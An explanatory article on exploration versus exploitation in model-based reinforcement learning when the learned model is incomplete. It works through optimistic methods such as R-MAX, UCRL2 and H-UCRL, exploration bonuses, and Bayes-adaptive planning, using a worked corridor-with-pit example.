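# Exploration versus exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning when the learned model is incomplete

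## How an agent plans with a learned model, and what goes wrong where the model has gaps

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. It does well by repeating what has worked (exploitation), but it also has to try other actions to find out whether they work better (exploration). For example, a delivery robot has to try new corridors to find a faster route, but if it keeps trying them it will deliver late and may run into a hazard such as a stairwell.

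In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent uses its experience to build a model that predicts what each action leads to, and it chooses actions by comparing the predictions. The model starts out incomplete and usually stays that way, because the agent visits only part of the environment. Researchers disagree about what the agent should do where the model has gaps. Some have it treat the unknown as good until tried, while others have it weigh every possibility by its probability. Others keep it where it has plenty of data, let it explore only within limits they can show to be safe, or have it learn about dangers from people and other agents.

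### States, rewards and values

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

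A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a state under a policy is the average return the policy earns from that state. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. It is also equivalent to assuming that the interaction stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.9, the agent plans as if it had about ten steps left, and a constant reward of r per step has value r/(1 − γ) = 10r.

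The best achievable values satisfy a recursive equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], with the sum running over all next states s′.

A learning agent has only estimates of an MDP's transition probabilities and rewards. If it knew them exactly and the MDP were small, it could solve this equation without taking any actions, and it would have nothing to explore.

Many tasks also come in episodes. When an episode ends, a reset from outside the agent puts it back in a starting state. This limits the damage from an otherwise permanent mistake to one episode. Most video games and simulators provide resets, but many places where a robot might work do not.

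### The cycle of acting, recording, refitting and planning

A model-free learner adjusts its values or its policy directly after each real step, without estimating the transition probabilities. It raises its estimate for an action that turned out better than expected and lowers it for one that turned out worse. This method is simple but needs a lot of experience. Murphy notes that strong model-free programs for Atari video games use millions of frames, equal to many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes.

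A model-based learner first estimates the transitions and rewards and can then try out actions in the model, where mistakes use up only computing time. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives this pair, a learned transition function and a reward predictor, as the narrow definition of a world model, a term that usually refers to a large neural network. Learning a model can greatly reduce the real experience an agent needs. The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) matched the final performance of model-free methods on several simulated control tasks. On one, a running figure called the half-cheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading model-free method and 125 times fewer than another.

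An agent can plan with a model in two common ways. In decision-time planning, it simulates many action sequences before each move, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the resulting state. In background planning, it uses simulated experience to train a policy, then follows that policy without looking ahead. With either method, the agent usually repeats a cycle of acting, recording the outcome, refitting the model, and planning with the new version.

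This form of the cycle goes back to Dyna, a family of programs that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton ran one of them in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and every other move earned 0. The program started with no information about the layout. At each real step, it chose a move, observed the next square and the reward, and stored the result in its model. It then updated its value for the square it had left and its tendency to choose that move there. Between real steps, it made the same updates for k moves simulated with the model.

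With k = 0, the program learned only by trial and error, and on each trip to the goal it learned roughly one more step of the route, working back from the goal. Simulated moves spread the goal's value much further back within a single trip. With k = 100, the program was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip.

A model also needs some prediction for moves that the agent has never made. In a later version of Dyna, Sutton assumed that an untried move yields no reward and leaves the agent where it is. He then changed the maze during the run by opening a shortcut after 3,000 steps, while the old, longer path stayed open. Two of the three versions he tested never found the shortcut. An agent that acts only on its predictions rarely tests moves from which it expects no gain, so a wrong prediction about those moves can last indefinitely. The third version found the shortcut because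 it added a bonus for each move, proportional to the square root of the number of steps since the agent last tried it. During the first 3,000 steps, before the shortcut opened, this version earned reward at a slightly lower rate because it kept rechecking the maze.

Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and co-workers, runs the same cycle with large neural networks. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues train three networks while the agent acts. The world model compresses images and other sensor data into a short code and predicts the codes and rewards that follow from each action. A critic estimates values, and an actor chooses actions. The actor learns from simulated sequences of 16 steps, each starting from a situation in the agent's recorded experience. With a discount factor of 0.997, about 95 percent of the value of a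 steady reward comes after those 16 steps, so the critic has to estimate that part.

With a single configuration, this third version of Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum. Scientific American (2025) reported that it took around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human. It may be slow partly because of how it explores. A term in the actor's objective rewards somewhat random choices, regardless of how much data the model has about a place.

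Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, as the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone. Its world model learns from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and according to Murphy the policy then improves purely in simulation. Nothing the policy does during training can correct the model, so the result depends on coverage, meaning the range of states and actions in the training data. Thousands of hours of varied play gave good coverage of Minecraft, but a new robot in a new building has no such data to learn from.

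### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent that explores needs to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, because visiting a state can reduce only the epistemic kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when no one has yet opened a door to see what is behind it. It would vanish with infinite data, though *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) points out that no realistic amount removes it completely. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as the roll of a die, which stays unpredictable however often one has rolled it.

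One long-standing tool for this is the Gaussian process. It is a statistical model that treats the unknown function (here, how the next state depends on the present state and action) as random, and assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs. For every input it returns a mean prediction and a variance, and the variance grows with distance from the data. Take a single observation, an initial variance of 1, and a similarity k that falls from 1 at the observed point towards 0 far away. The variance that remains at another point is

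1 − k²/(1 + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the observation. A common choice for the similarity is k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly similarity fades. With σ² = 0.01, the remaining variance is about 0.01 at the observed point, 0.64 at distance ℓ and practically 1 at distance 3ℓ. This remaining variance is the epistemic part. The noise σ² is the aleatoric part, and the model keeps it as a separate term.

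Gaussian processes learn quickly from little data but scale poorly to many dimensions. Chua and colleagues add that Gaussian processes assume smooth dynamics, which suits robots badly because a robot's motion changes abruptly whenever a foot or gripper touches something. Neural networks handle both problems better, but a single network gives no usable measure of the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. It can output a variance with each prediction, but training fits that variance to the noise in the data, and Chua and colleagues warn that it takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data.

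Their solution was an ensemble of five networks. Each network trains on its own resampled dataset, which the program makes by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N on record, and each predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The total variance of the combined prediction then splits in two:

total variance = average of the five variances + variance of the five means.

The average variance estimates the aleatoric part, and the spread of the means, called ensemble disagreement, estimates the epistemic part. The five networks make similar predictions where data are dense, because their training sets contain nearly the same evidence, but their predictions can diverge where data are sparse. An event recorded only once has about a 37 percent chance of being missing from any one network's dataset, so on average nearly two of the five networks are trained without it. Disagreement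 is still only an estimate, since five networks with the same design can make the same wrong prediction.

### Regret, cost and the safety budget

Regret is the usual measure of the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one for the environment. Over a series of episodes, it is the sum of the differences between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent actually used. Too much exploration raises regret, and so does too little, because an agent that settles early on a mediocre policy loses reward in every later episode.

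Regret measures reward and damage on one scale, so enough reward can make up for any amount of damage. Designers who want to prevent this add a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 whenever a robot falls over and 0 otherwise. The agent then looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit, the safety budget. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP.

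The budget limits only an average, which Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues consider insufficient in many situations (*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, 2026). A budget of 0.01 falls per episode allows an expected ten falls over a thousand training episodes. That may be acceptable if a technician can set the robot upright again. But if the first fall destroys the robot, a policy that uses the whole budget has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing the thousand episodes.

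### How a gap in the model does harm

Sometimes the agent deliberately enters an unknown region to collect useful data and encounters a hazard there. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a key challenge of safe exploration, because the agent must satisfy its constraints despite its uncertainty while visiting the places where it is uncertain, which yield the most informative data. Control engineers use the term dual control for steering a system while learning about it.

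An agent can also come to harm when it is not exploring. It plans a route through the unknown region because its model has filled the gap with a wrong prediction. A network that has learned from flat floors will also produce a prediction for a stairwell, quite possibly more flat floor. According to Murphy, when an agent fits a model once and then plans with it, the policy queries the model in states without data, gets unreliable predictions, and learns the wrong thing. Errors also compound, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so a long simulation drifts further from the recorded data. The planner's search makes this worse, since it compares many plans and tends to choose those whose value the model overestimates, which is called model exploitation.

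The two cases call for different remedies. An agent that explores on purpose already treats the region as unknown, and a better estimate of its uncertainty will not settle whether the visit is worth the danger. An agent that plans through a gap by mistake treats the region as known, so a reliable warning would solve most of the problem by letting the planner assign the route a lower value or avoid it.

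The learning cycle usually corrects an overestimate even without a warning that the model is wrong. The agent goes where the model's predictions are too optimistic, records the worse outcome, and refits the model. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a small self-balancing robot, the Mini Wheelbot, that learned to race this way. The robot gathered data, a computer used it to retrain the ensemble and improve the policy in simulation, and the robot then ran the new policy to gather more. After 11 minutes of real driving, it clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. Their method also cuts simulations short where the ensemble's uncertainty grows too large. But this kind of correction requires the agent to be able to continue after a mistake, and a robot disabled by a fall down a stairwell cannot act on the very informative transition it recorded.

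### A corridor with a possible pit

The following example compares the rival rules on the same numbers, using a discount factor of 0.9. The agent knows a route that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, so the route's value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Next to it is a corridor the agent has never tried, and what the agent knows is consistent with three possibilities.

| What the corridor is | Probability | What happens on entering | Value |
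|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | 0.3 | The agent earns 1 a step from then on | 10 |
| A pit with no way out | h | The agent earns nothing from then on | 0 |
| A dead end | 0.7 − h | The agent loses one step, then resumes the known route | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

The probability h of a pit can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. All the uncertainty is epistemic, because the corridor is already one of the three things and a single visit would reveal which. The pit is a trap in the technical sense, meaning a set of states from which the agent can no longer reach the rest of the environment.

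If the corridor is a shortcut, an agent that never enters it gives up 10 − 5 = 5. If it is a pit, an agent that walks in gives up 5 − 0 = 5. The regret is the same for both mistakes, although only the agent that stayed out can still choose differently at the next step.

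## The case for optimism: treat the unknown as good until tried

An optimistic agent assumes that any action it has not tried is as good as possible until its own data show otherwise. An agent that underrates an untried action may avoid it and never discover the error, as happened to two of Sutton's Dyna programs. Optimism leads the agent to try the action, after which it either earns the reward it expected or records a worse result and lowers its estimate. A finite environment has a limited number of untried actions, so the agent can make only a limited number of these overestimates before it behaves almost as well as possible.

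For years, researchers used versions of this rule, such as Sutton's bonus for moves not tried recently, without a proof that it worked. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) note in *R-max* that a 1996 survey listed the idea under "Ad-Hoc Techniques", and they set out to justify it formally.

### E3 and R-MAX

Their work built on E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh first presented in 1998. It was the first algorithm proven to learn near-optimal behaviour in a general MDP in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of states, not exponentially. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gives the full account.

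In E3, a state is known once the agent has tried every action there often enough for its estimates to be accurate. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often. In a known state, it computes two plans using a reduced model in which every exit from the known region leads to the same extra state. One plan maximizes reward inside the known region, and the other maximizes the chance of leaving it within T steps. The agent follows the reward plan if its return is close to the best achievable, and the exit plan otherwise.

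Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of the two plans always works. If the best policy for the real environment earns its reward inside the known region, the agent can find an equally good plan there. If that policy often leaves the region, the agent can find a way out, and it will then gather data about an unknown state.

R-MAX, the algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz, needs only one plan, because it builds the attraction of the unknown into the model. It assumes that the agent can recognise each state and knows the largest possible reward, Rmax. It then works as follows:

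1. The agent sets up a model with all N real states and one imaginary state. It marks every state-action pair as unknown. In the model, each unknown pair pays Rmax and leads to the imaginary state, where every action pays Rmax forever.
2. It computes the policy that earns the most in this model over the next T steps, and follows it for T steps or until another pair becomes known.
3. After each real step, it records the next state and, the first time it tries a pair, the reward.
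4. When it has K records for a pair, it marks the pair as known, replaces the imaginary transition with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

The agent always follows the best plan under its model, so it never chooses between exploring and exploiting. Whether that plan includes untried actions depends on how the rewards the model assumes for them compare with known rewards.

The proof is short. Let U* be the best average reward per step that any policy can earn over T steps, and let p be the probability that the agent tries an unknown pair during those steps. The model pays at least as much as the real environment everywhere, so the agent's plan is worth at least U* in the model. Once the estimates for known pairs are accurate, the model and the environment agree on every path that contains only known pairs. They can differ only on the other paths, which have total probability p, and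 there by at most Rmax. Therefore

actual average reward ≥ U* − p · Rmax.

With Rmax = 1, an optimistic agent that earns 0.1 less per step than it could must have at least a 10 percent chance of trying an unknown state-action pair within the next T steps. Each pair becomes known after K tries, so these shortfalls cannot go on indefinitely.

The proof requires a very large threshold K, whose main term is (4NT · Rmax/ε)³, where ε is the permitted error. For a maze of 54 squares with T = 50, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ visits to every state-action pair, although in a maze without randomness one visit to each pair is enough to learn its outcome. The theorem shows how the required experience grows with the size of the problem, and a practical program would use a far smaller K.

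### UCRL2 and the diameter

R-MAX makes no use of what it has observed about a pair's transitions until the count reaches K. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm, UCRL2, that reduces its optimism gradually as data come in. After n tries of a state-action pair, UCRL2 considers every set of transition probabilities whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

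√(14 · S · log(2At/δ) / n),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the current step and δ the accepted probability of failure. A similar interval surrounds the average reward. The permitted difference shrinks with the square root of n, so four times as much data halves it. Together these ranges define a set of plausible MDPs, which contains the true one with high probability.

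The agent picks the MDP in this set that would let it earn the most reward, along with the best policy for that MDP. It computes both by solving a variant of the value equation. For each state-action pair, it raises the probability of the most valuable next state by half the permitted difference and takes the same amount from the least valuable ones. The agent follows the resulting policy until it has doubled its number of tries for some pair, then recalculates and continues without needing a reset.

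To say how well this works, Jaksch and colleagues defined the diameter D of an MDP. For any two states, find the policy that travels from one to the other in the fewest steps on average. D is the largest of these averages over all pairs of states:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of [ min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′ ].

With rewards between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

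34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Regret here is the difference between T times the best long-run average reward and the agent's total reward over T steps. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows as √T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

The diameter D matters because it limits how much reward the agent can lose from a wrong prediction. Suppose the agent expects an action to lead to a valuable state but ends up in a poor one. It can still reach the valuable state in at most D steps on average, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most D, so landing in the wrong one loses at most D.

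Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there is some MDP on which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, their upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of about √(DS). Later optimistic algorithms reduced the upper bound to the order of D√(SAT) under additional assumptions, according to *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019).

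Like the threshold in R-MAX, the bound is very loose in practice. Regret can never exceed 1 per step. On a grid of 54 squares with four moves in each, where any square is within 20 steps of any other, the bound with δ = 0.05 improves on that limit only after about 150 billion steps.

Jaksch and colleagues also adapt UCRL2 to environments that change, as Sutton's maze did when the shortcut opened. The algorithm restarts from scratch at intervals that lengthen over time, on a schedule that depends on how many changes will occur. Its regret then grows with T^(2/3), faster than √T but still slowly enough that the average regret per step approaches zero.

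### What a trap does to the guarantees

If the untried corridor contains a pit with no way out, the expected travel time from the pit to any other state is infinite. D is then infinite too, and the bound for UCRL2 no longer limits regret. The argument behind the bound also fails, because it relies on the agent being able to walk back from a mistake. Jaksch and colleagues remark that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting regret bounds on any algorithm, because a learner that tries inferior actions may end up in a bad part of the environment.

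The theorems for E3 and R-MAX still hold when the environment contains a trap, but only because they compare the agent with a weaker standard. For average reward, the standard is what the best policy earns from its worst starting state. If the environment contains a trap that gives no reward, the worst starting state is the trap and the standard is zero, so an agent caught there meets it. For discounted reward, Kearns and Singh require the agent to reach some state from which it has a near-optimal policy. Every policy is equally good in the trap, so an agent caught there meets this requirement too.

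Brafman and Tennenholtz defend the weaker standard, which expects a learner to reach near-optimal behaviour only in states it can visit many times. Suppose that in some state only action a is good and every other action leads to a place of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge cannot know that a is the right choice until it has tried the others. This argument is sound, and it applies to every learner that starts with no information about which actions are dangerous. But it does not show that such a learner should try the other actions when some of them may be irreversible.

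### Optimism with continuous states

R-MAX and UCRL2 count visits, which is useless for a robot arm that never returns to exactly the same joint angles. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) replaces the counts with an estimate of the learned model's epistemic uncertainty. Its algorithm, H-UCRL, requires a calibrated model, meaning that for every state and action, the true next state lies within β · σ(s, a) of the mean prediction μ(s, a), where σ is the uncertainty and β is a scaling factor.

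Searching for the best combination of policy and plausible model is generally intractable. Curi and colleagues avoid the search by giving the planner imaginary extra controls η, one for each dimension of the state, with values between −1 and 1:

next state = μ(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) · η.

The planner chooses the action a and the imaginary controls η together, as if the robot had extra motors, but the robot carries out only a. For example, if the model predicts that a push will move a cart by 1 metre, with σ = 0.1 and β = 2, the planner can choose any movement from 0.8 to 1.2 metres as the outcome. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and the imaginary controls lose their effect. An ordinary planner can solve this enlarged problem, so optimism can be added to existing methods.

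H-UCRL is deliberate model exploitation within stated error bounds, and it relies on real visits to correct the overestimates. This works only if the bounds are right and the agent can try again, so Curi and colleagues assume a reset after every episode. For Gaussian process models, they prove that average regret falls to zero, but their regret bound grows exponentially with episode length.

Experiments by Curi and colleagues show when optimism helps. In one, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright. It earned reward only near the top and incurred a penalty for each movement. Staying still scores zero and moving a little scores less, so small random variations teach the agent to keep still. The experiment compared H-UCRL with a greedy planner, which maximises the average prediction, and with Thompson sampling, which plans with one model drawn at random from the plausible ones. Without a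 penalty, all three solved the task. At a penalty weight of 0.1 the greedy planner succeeded only some of the time, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded.

H-UCRL also learned faster on the half-cheetah, at every penalty level including zero. But on two robot-arm tasks, where the reward rises steadily as the arm or an object approaches its target, all the methods did equally well. When Curi and colleagues changed one of these tasks to reward only arrival near the target, H-UCRL again did better than the other methods. Optimism helps most when an agent must get through poor or uninformative results to reach a good one, and adds little when the reward already guides the agent toward the goal.

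### Exploration bonuses and the search for novelty

A simpler way to be optimistic is to add a bonus to the reward wherever the agent lacks data. With countable states, a common choice is β/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. If β = 1, the bonus is 1 after the first try and 0.1 after a hundred. A large enough β keeps the agent's value estimates above the true values with high probability, so guarantees like those for UCRL2 apply.

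Programs with neural networks need a substitute for the count, and one candidate is the model's prediction error. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this confuses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. An agent with such a bonus could keep watching dice rolls even though it can't learn to predict them. They add that a bonus changes the task, so one that never fades can draw the final policy away from the best solution. They prefer a bonus for information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the model's parameters, and they prove that this bonus converges to zero once the agent knows the environment well. Their planning method, which combines the bonus with simulated trajectories, substantially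 outperformed the alternatives they tested in tasks with rare rewards or none.

Some agents ignore the task reward and search only for what is new. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which learns a world model from images while an ensemble of small networks predicts the model's next internal code. The agent uses the model to train a policy that seeks out places where the ensemble's predictions disagree. Because this training happens in simulation, the policy can aim for new places before the agent has visited them, whereas an agent that computes its novelty bonus only after a visit seeks out places that are no longer new.

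Disagreement also handles random outcomes such as dice rolls. Each ensemble member learns to predict the average outcome, so after enough rolls they all agree, even though the next roll remains random. When Plan2Explore is later given a task, it can use its world model to work out a policy with little or no further experience. It achieved the best results of its time in this setting across 20 control tasks. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) builds on the same disagreement measure, with an agent that first travels to a well-chosen goal and then explores from there.

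Optimism about reward and the search for novelty often lead to the same behaviour, but they differ once the agent has found something good. Suppose the known route already gave a reward of 1 per step, the maximum possible. An optimistic agent would then have no reason to enter the corridor, because even its optimistic estimate of the reward there would be no higher. A novelty-seeking agent would enter anyway and keep investigating every other gap in its model, including those that have no bearing on reward. This extra exploration is worthwhile if the agent will face many different tasks later, because it widens the model's coverage. For a single task, it exposes the agent to more hazards with no prospect of more reward.

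### Results from 2026

Researchers have recently tried to make these signals reliable in large networks and to find new uses for them. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) applies curiosity to perception by using a world model to steer a robot towards experiences that will improve its vision model.

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to help a robot find things it cannot see. A world model that predicts a single future will place a fridge where fridges stood in its training data, even if the fridge in this kitchen is on the other side. EpicWorldModel generates several possible futures for each plan. The planner scores a plan by how close these futures come to the goal and adds a bonus for how much they vary, so the robot tends to look where it is unsure what it will find.

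In simulated kitchens, when less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, the bonus raised successes from 1 to 5 out of 6 episodes. When the fridge was almost fully visible, successes fell from 21 to 19 out of 22. These samples are small, but the pattern fits the results for H-UCRL, since exploring helps when the goal is hard to find and distracts when it is in plain view. Feng and colleagues train the model beforehand on recorded data, and the variation in its predictions reflects uncertainty about the hidden contents of a room rather than gaps in the robot's knowledge of how things move.

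Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, question whether optimism needs a model of the environment. Their program, DEVOTE, directly estimates uncertainty about an action's long-term value, which is the uncertainty that matters for a decision. It starts with a fixed random function and trains a network to cancel that function wherever the agent has data. The remainder is close to zero in familiar places and large elsewhere. Another network estimates how much of this remainder the agent can expect to encounter later, and the exploring policy maximises the sum of that estimate and the expected reward.

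Making this work required several fixes. In a simple test, an ordinary ensemble showed almost no uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data, where uncertainty should have been high. The networks also gradually lost their ability to learn because the places worth exploring kept shifting. Diaz-Bone and colleagues had to periodically mix new random values into the networks' weights.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with several other methods, including SOMBRL, an optimistic method from 2025 that bases its bonus on the uncertainty of a learned world model. In three tests without any task reward, DEVOTE reached more of the environment than every other method in two and equalled the best in the third. SOMBRL was the most consistent of the other methods, beating undirected exploration in all three. The comparison does not fully test planning with models, because the researchers adapted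 SOMBRL to learn from real experience instead of simulated trajectories. Although it has no theoretical guarantee, DEVOTE also collected the most reward in two tasks where an easy reward leads the agent into a dead end, such as a maze that rewards a four-legged robot for moving towards the goal while a wall blocks the direct path.

The tests of H-UCRL, EpicWorldModel and DEVOTE all ran in simulators, where each episode starts afresh. They measure how quickly an optimistic agent finds what it is looking for when a bad outcome can ruin at most one episode.

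### The optimist at the corridor

In the corridor example, the largest possible reward is 1 per step, so R-MAX values the untried corridor at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that picks the most favourable plausible model, as UCRL2 does, assumes the corridor is a shortcut and also values it at 10. The known route is worth only 5, so both agents enter the corridor. Neither calculation uses h, the probability of a pit.

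What the optimist can expect does depend on h. The average value of entering is

0.3 × 10 + h × 0 + (0.7 − h) × 4.5 = 6.15 − 4.5h.

At h = 0.1 this is 5.7, which is 0.7 more than the known route. At h = 0.3 it is 4.8, which is 0.2 less. At h = 0.7, when every corridor that is not a shortcut is a pit, the optimist still enters and averages 2 less than the known route.

Resets would justify optimism even in that last case. Suppose the agent returns to the entrance after each episode, remembers what it found, and earns the values in the table each time. With probability 0.3 it has found the shortcut, which is worth an extra 5 in every later episode, or 1.5 on average. After the initial loss of 2, the expected net gain over three episodes is 1. Some methods are designed to keep this advantage without resets by being optimistic about reward only among plans that satisfy a safety limit.

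Without resets or such a limit, the danger grows with the number of places to try. Suppose there is a long row of independent corridors like this one. After each dead end, the optimist returns to the known route and enters the next corridor, stopping only when it finds a shortcut or falls into a pit. It ends in a pit with probability h/(0.3 + h), which is 25 percent at h = 0.1 and 50 percent at h = 0.3. A more general theorem covers agents that never stop trying everything.

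## The Bayesian case: weigh what might be learned against what might be lost

A Bayesian agent takes into account h, the probability of a pit, which the optimist's calculation leaves out. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every environment it might be in, and after each observation it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. It then looks for the plan with the highest average return over these environments, weighted by their probabilities.

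Such an agent needs no separate rule for exploring. If an untried action might reveal something useful, the agent can plan to use the discovery, which raises the action's average return. A chance of disaster lowers that average.

### Beliefs as part of the state

The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed this idea in 1960 as dual control. Steering a system can conflict with learning about it. Someone driving an unfamiliar car, for instance, may brake hard on an empty road to learn how the brakes respond. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best compromise. This method computes the value of each situation from the values of those that follow it, but the computation is often impractical.

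The modern form of the idea is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its state is a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the agent's belief, meaning its current probabilities for the possible environments. Murphy gives the value equation:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ].

Here P(s′ | s, b, a) is the transition probability averaged over the environments, weighted by b, and b′ is the updated belief after the agent sees the move to s′. The agent knows its own belief and can work out how each observation would change it, so everything in this equation is known and the learning problem becomes a planning problem.

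In a small MDP, the belief can be a table of counts. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for a door, then sees the door open three times and stick once. The agent predicts that the door will open next time with probability (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. Each further try changes the counts and so leads to a new state of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, even if the agent has not moved.

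A Bayes-optimal policy is the best an agent can do given its prior, but it is not the best policy for the real environment. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent following a Bayes-optimal policy has to explore first, so it typically earns less reward early on than an agent that already knows the environment.

### The corridor with beliefs included

On the known route the agent learns nothing about the corridor, so the route is still worth 5. Entering the corridor is worth 6.15 − 4.5h on average, as before, so the Bayesian agent enters at h = 0.1 (5.7) and stays out at h = 0.3 (4.8). The break-even point is h = 1.15/4.5, or about 0.256.

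Judged by the next reward alone, entering is always a mistake, since it pays 0.3 on average and the known route pays 0.5. Only the later rewards can justify it, so the break-even point depends on the discount factor:

break-even h = 0.7 − 0.4/γ.

With γ = 0.99, the break-even point rises to about 0.296. As γ approaches 1, the step lost at a dead end stops mattering and the break-even point approaches 0.3, the probability of a shortcut, because a shortcut gains exactly as much as a pit loses. With γ below about 0.57, the agent stays out even if a pit is impossible.

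The same calculation also tells the agent when to gather information without taking the risk. Suppose it can spend one step, without reward, shining a lamp into the corridor to see what it is. It would then enter only a shortcut, so the lamp is worth

0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5) = 5.85,

whatever the value of h. At h = 0.1 this beats both walking in (5.7) and staying on the known route (5). Walking straight in is better only if h is below about 0.067. An optimist, by contrast, values the lamp at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and walking in at 10, so it never uses the lamp.

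A Bayesian agent can weigh the danger and still accept it. In the long row of independent corridors, without a lamp, the break-even point for each corridor is again about 0.256. At h = 0.1 the Bayesian agent keeps entering and, like the optimist, has a 25 percent probability of ending in a pit. It enters because the row is worth about 6.5 on average, compared with 5 for the known route. A designer who finds that probability unacceptable has to assign the pit a value below 0 or add a safety limit, since the agent is acting as its rewards and beliefs imply.

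### Searching a tree of beliefs

Exact planning is feasible only for tiny problems because the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with each step of lookahead. With two actions and two possible outcomes for each, every step has four continuations. Looking ahead 10 steps means considering about a million histories, and 20 steps about a trillion.

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced an approximation called BAMCP, which examines only the promising part of this tree. Before each real move, it repeats the following steps until its time runs out:

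1. It draws one environment at random from the current posterior.
2. It simulates a sequence of actions in that environment. At each point in the tree it picks the action with the highest average return so far, plus a bonus for actions that few simulations have tried.
3. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds the history and finishes the run with a simple policy.
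4. It uses the run's return to update the averages of all the actions along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average. Guez and colleagues prove that, with enough simulations, this converges to the Bayes-optimal choice.

The value equation requires an updated belief after every step, but BAMCP never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree because its sampling updates the belief automatically. Of 1,000 simulations that enter the corridor at h = 0.1, about 300 use an environment with a shortcut, 100 one with a pit and 600 one with a dead end. Only the 300 with a shortcut reach the branch where the agent has just received a reward of 1, so everything the program calculates on that branch assumes a shortcut, as an updated belief would. This requires the program to pick actions based only on the simulated history, not on which environment it has drawn.

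BAMCP did best on all four standard tasks in the comparison. On the easiest, it scored 388 to 386 for BEB, which plans with the average model and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The gap was larger on a harder grid task (32.7 to 10) and in a maze (965 to 185). Guez and colleagues observe that the early behaviour of bonus-based methods is very sensitive to the size of the bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.

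BAMCP needed up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step on these small problems. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that BAMCP has succeeded in tasks with discrete states and actions, a category that excludes most robots. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead trains a network on many related tasks until it can update beliefs approximately.

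### Posterior sampling

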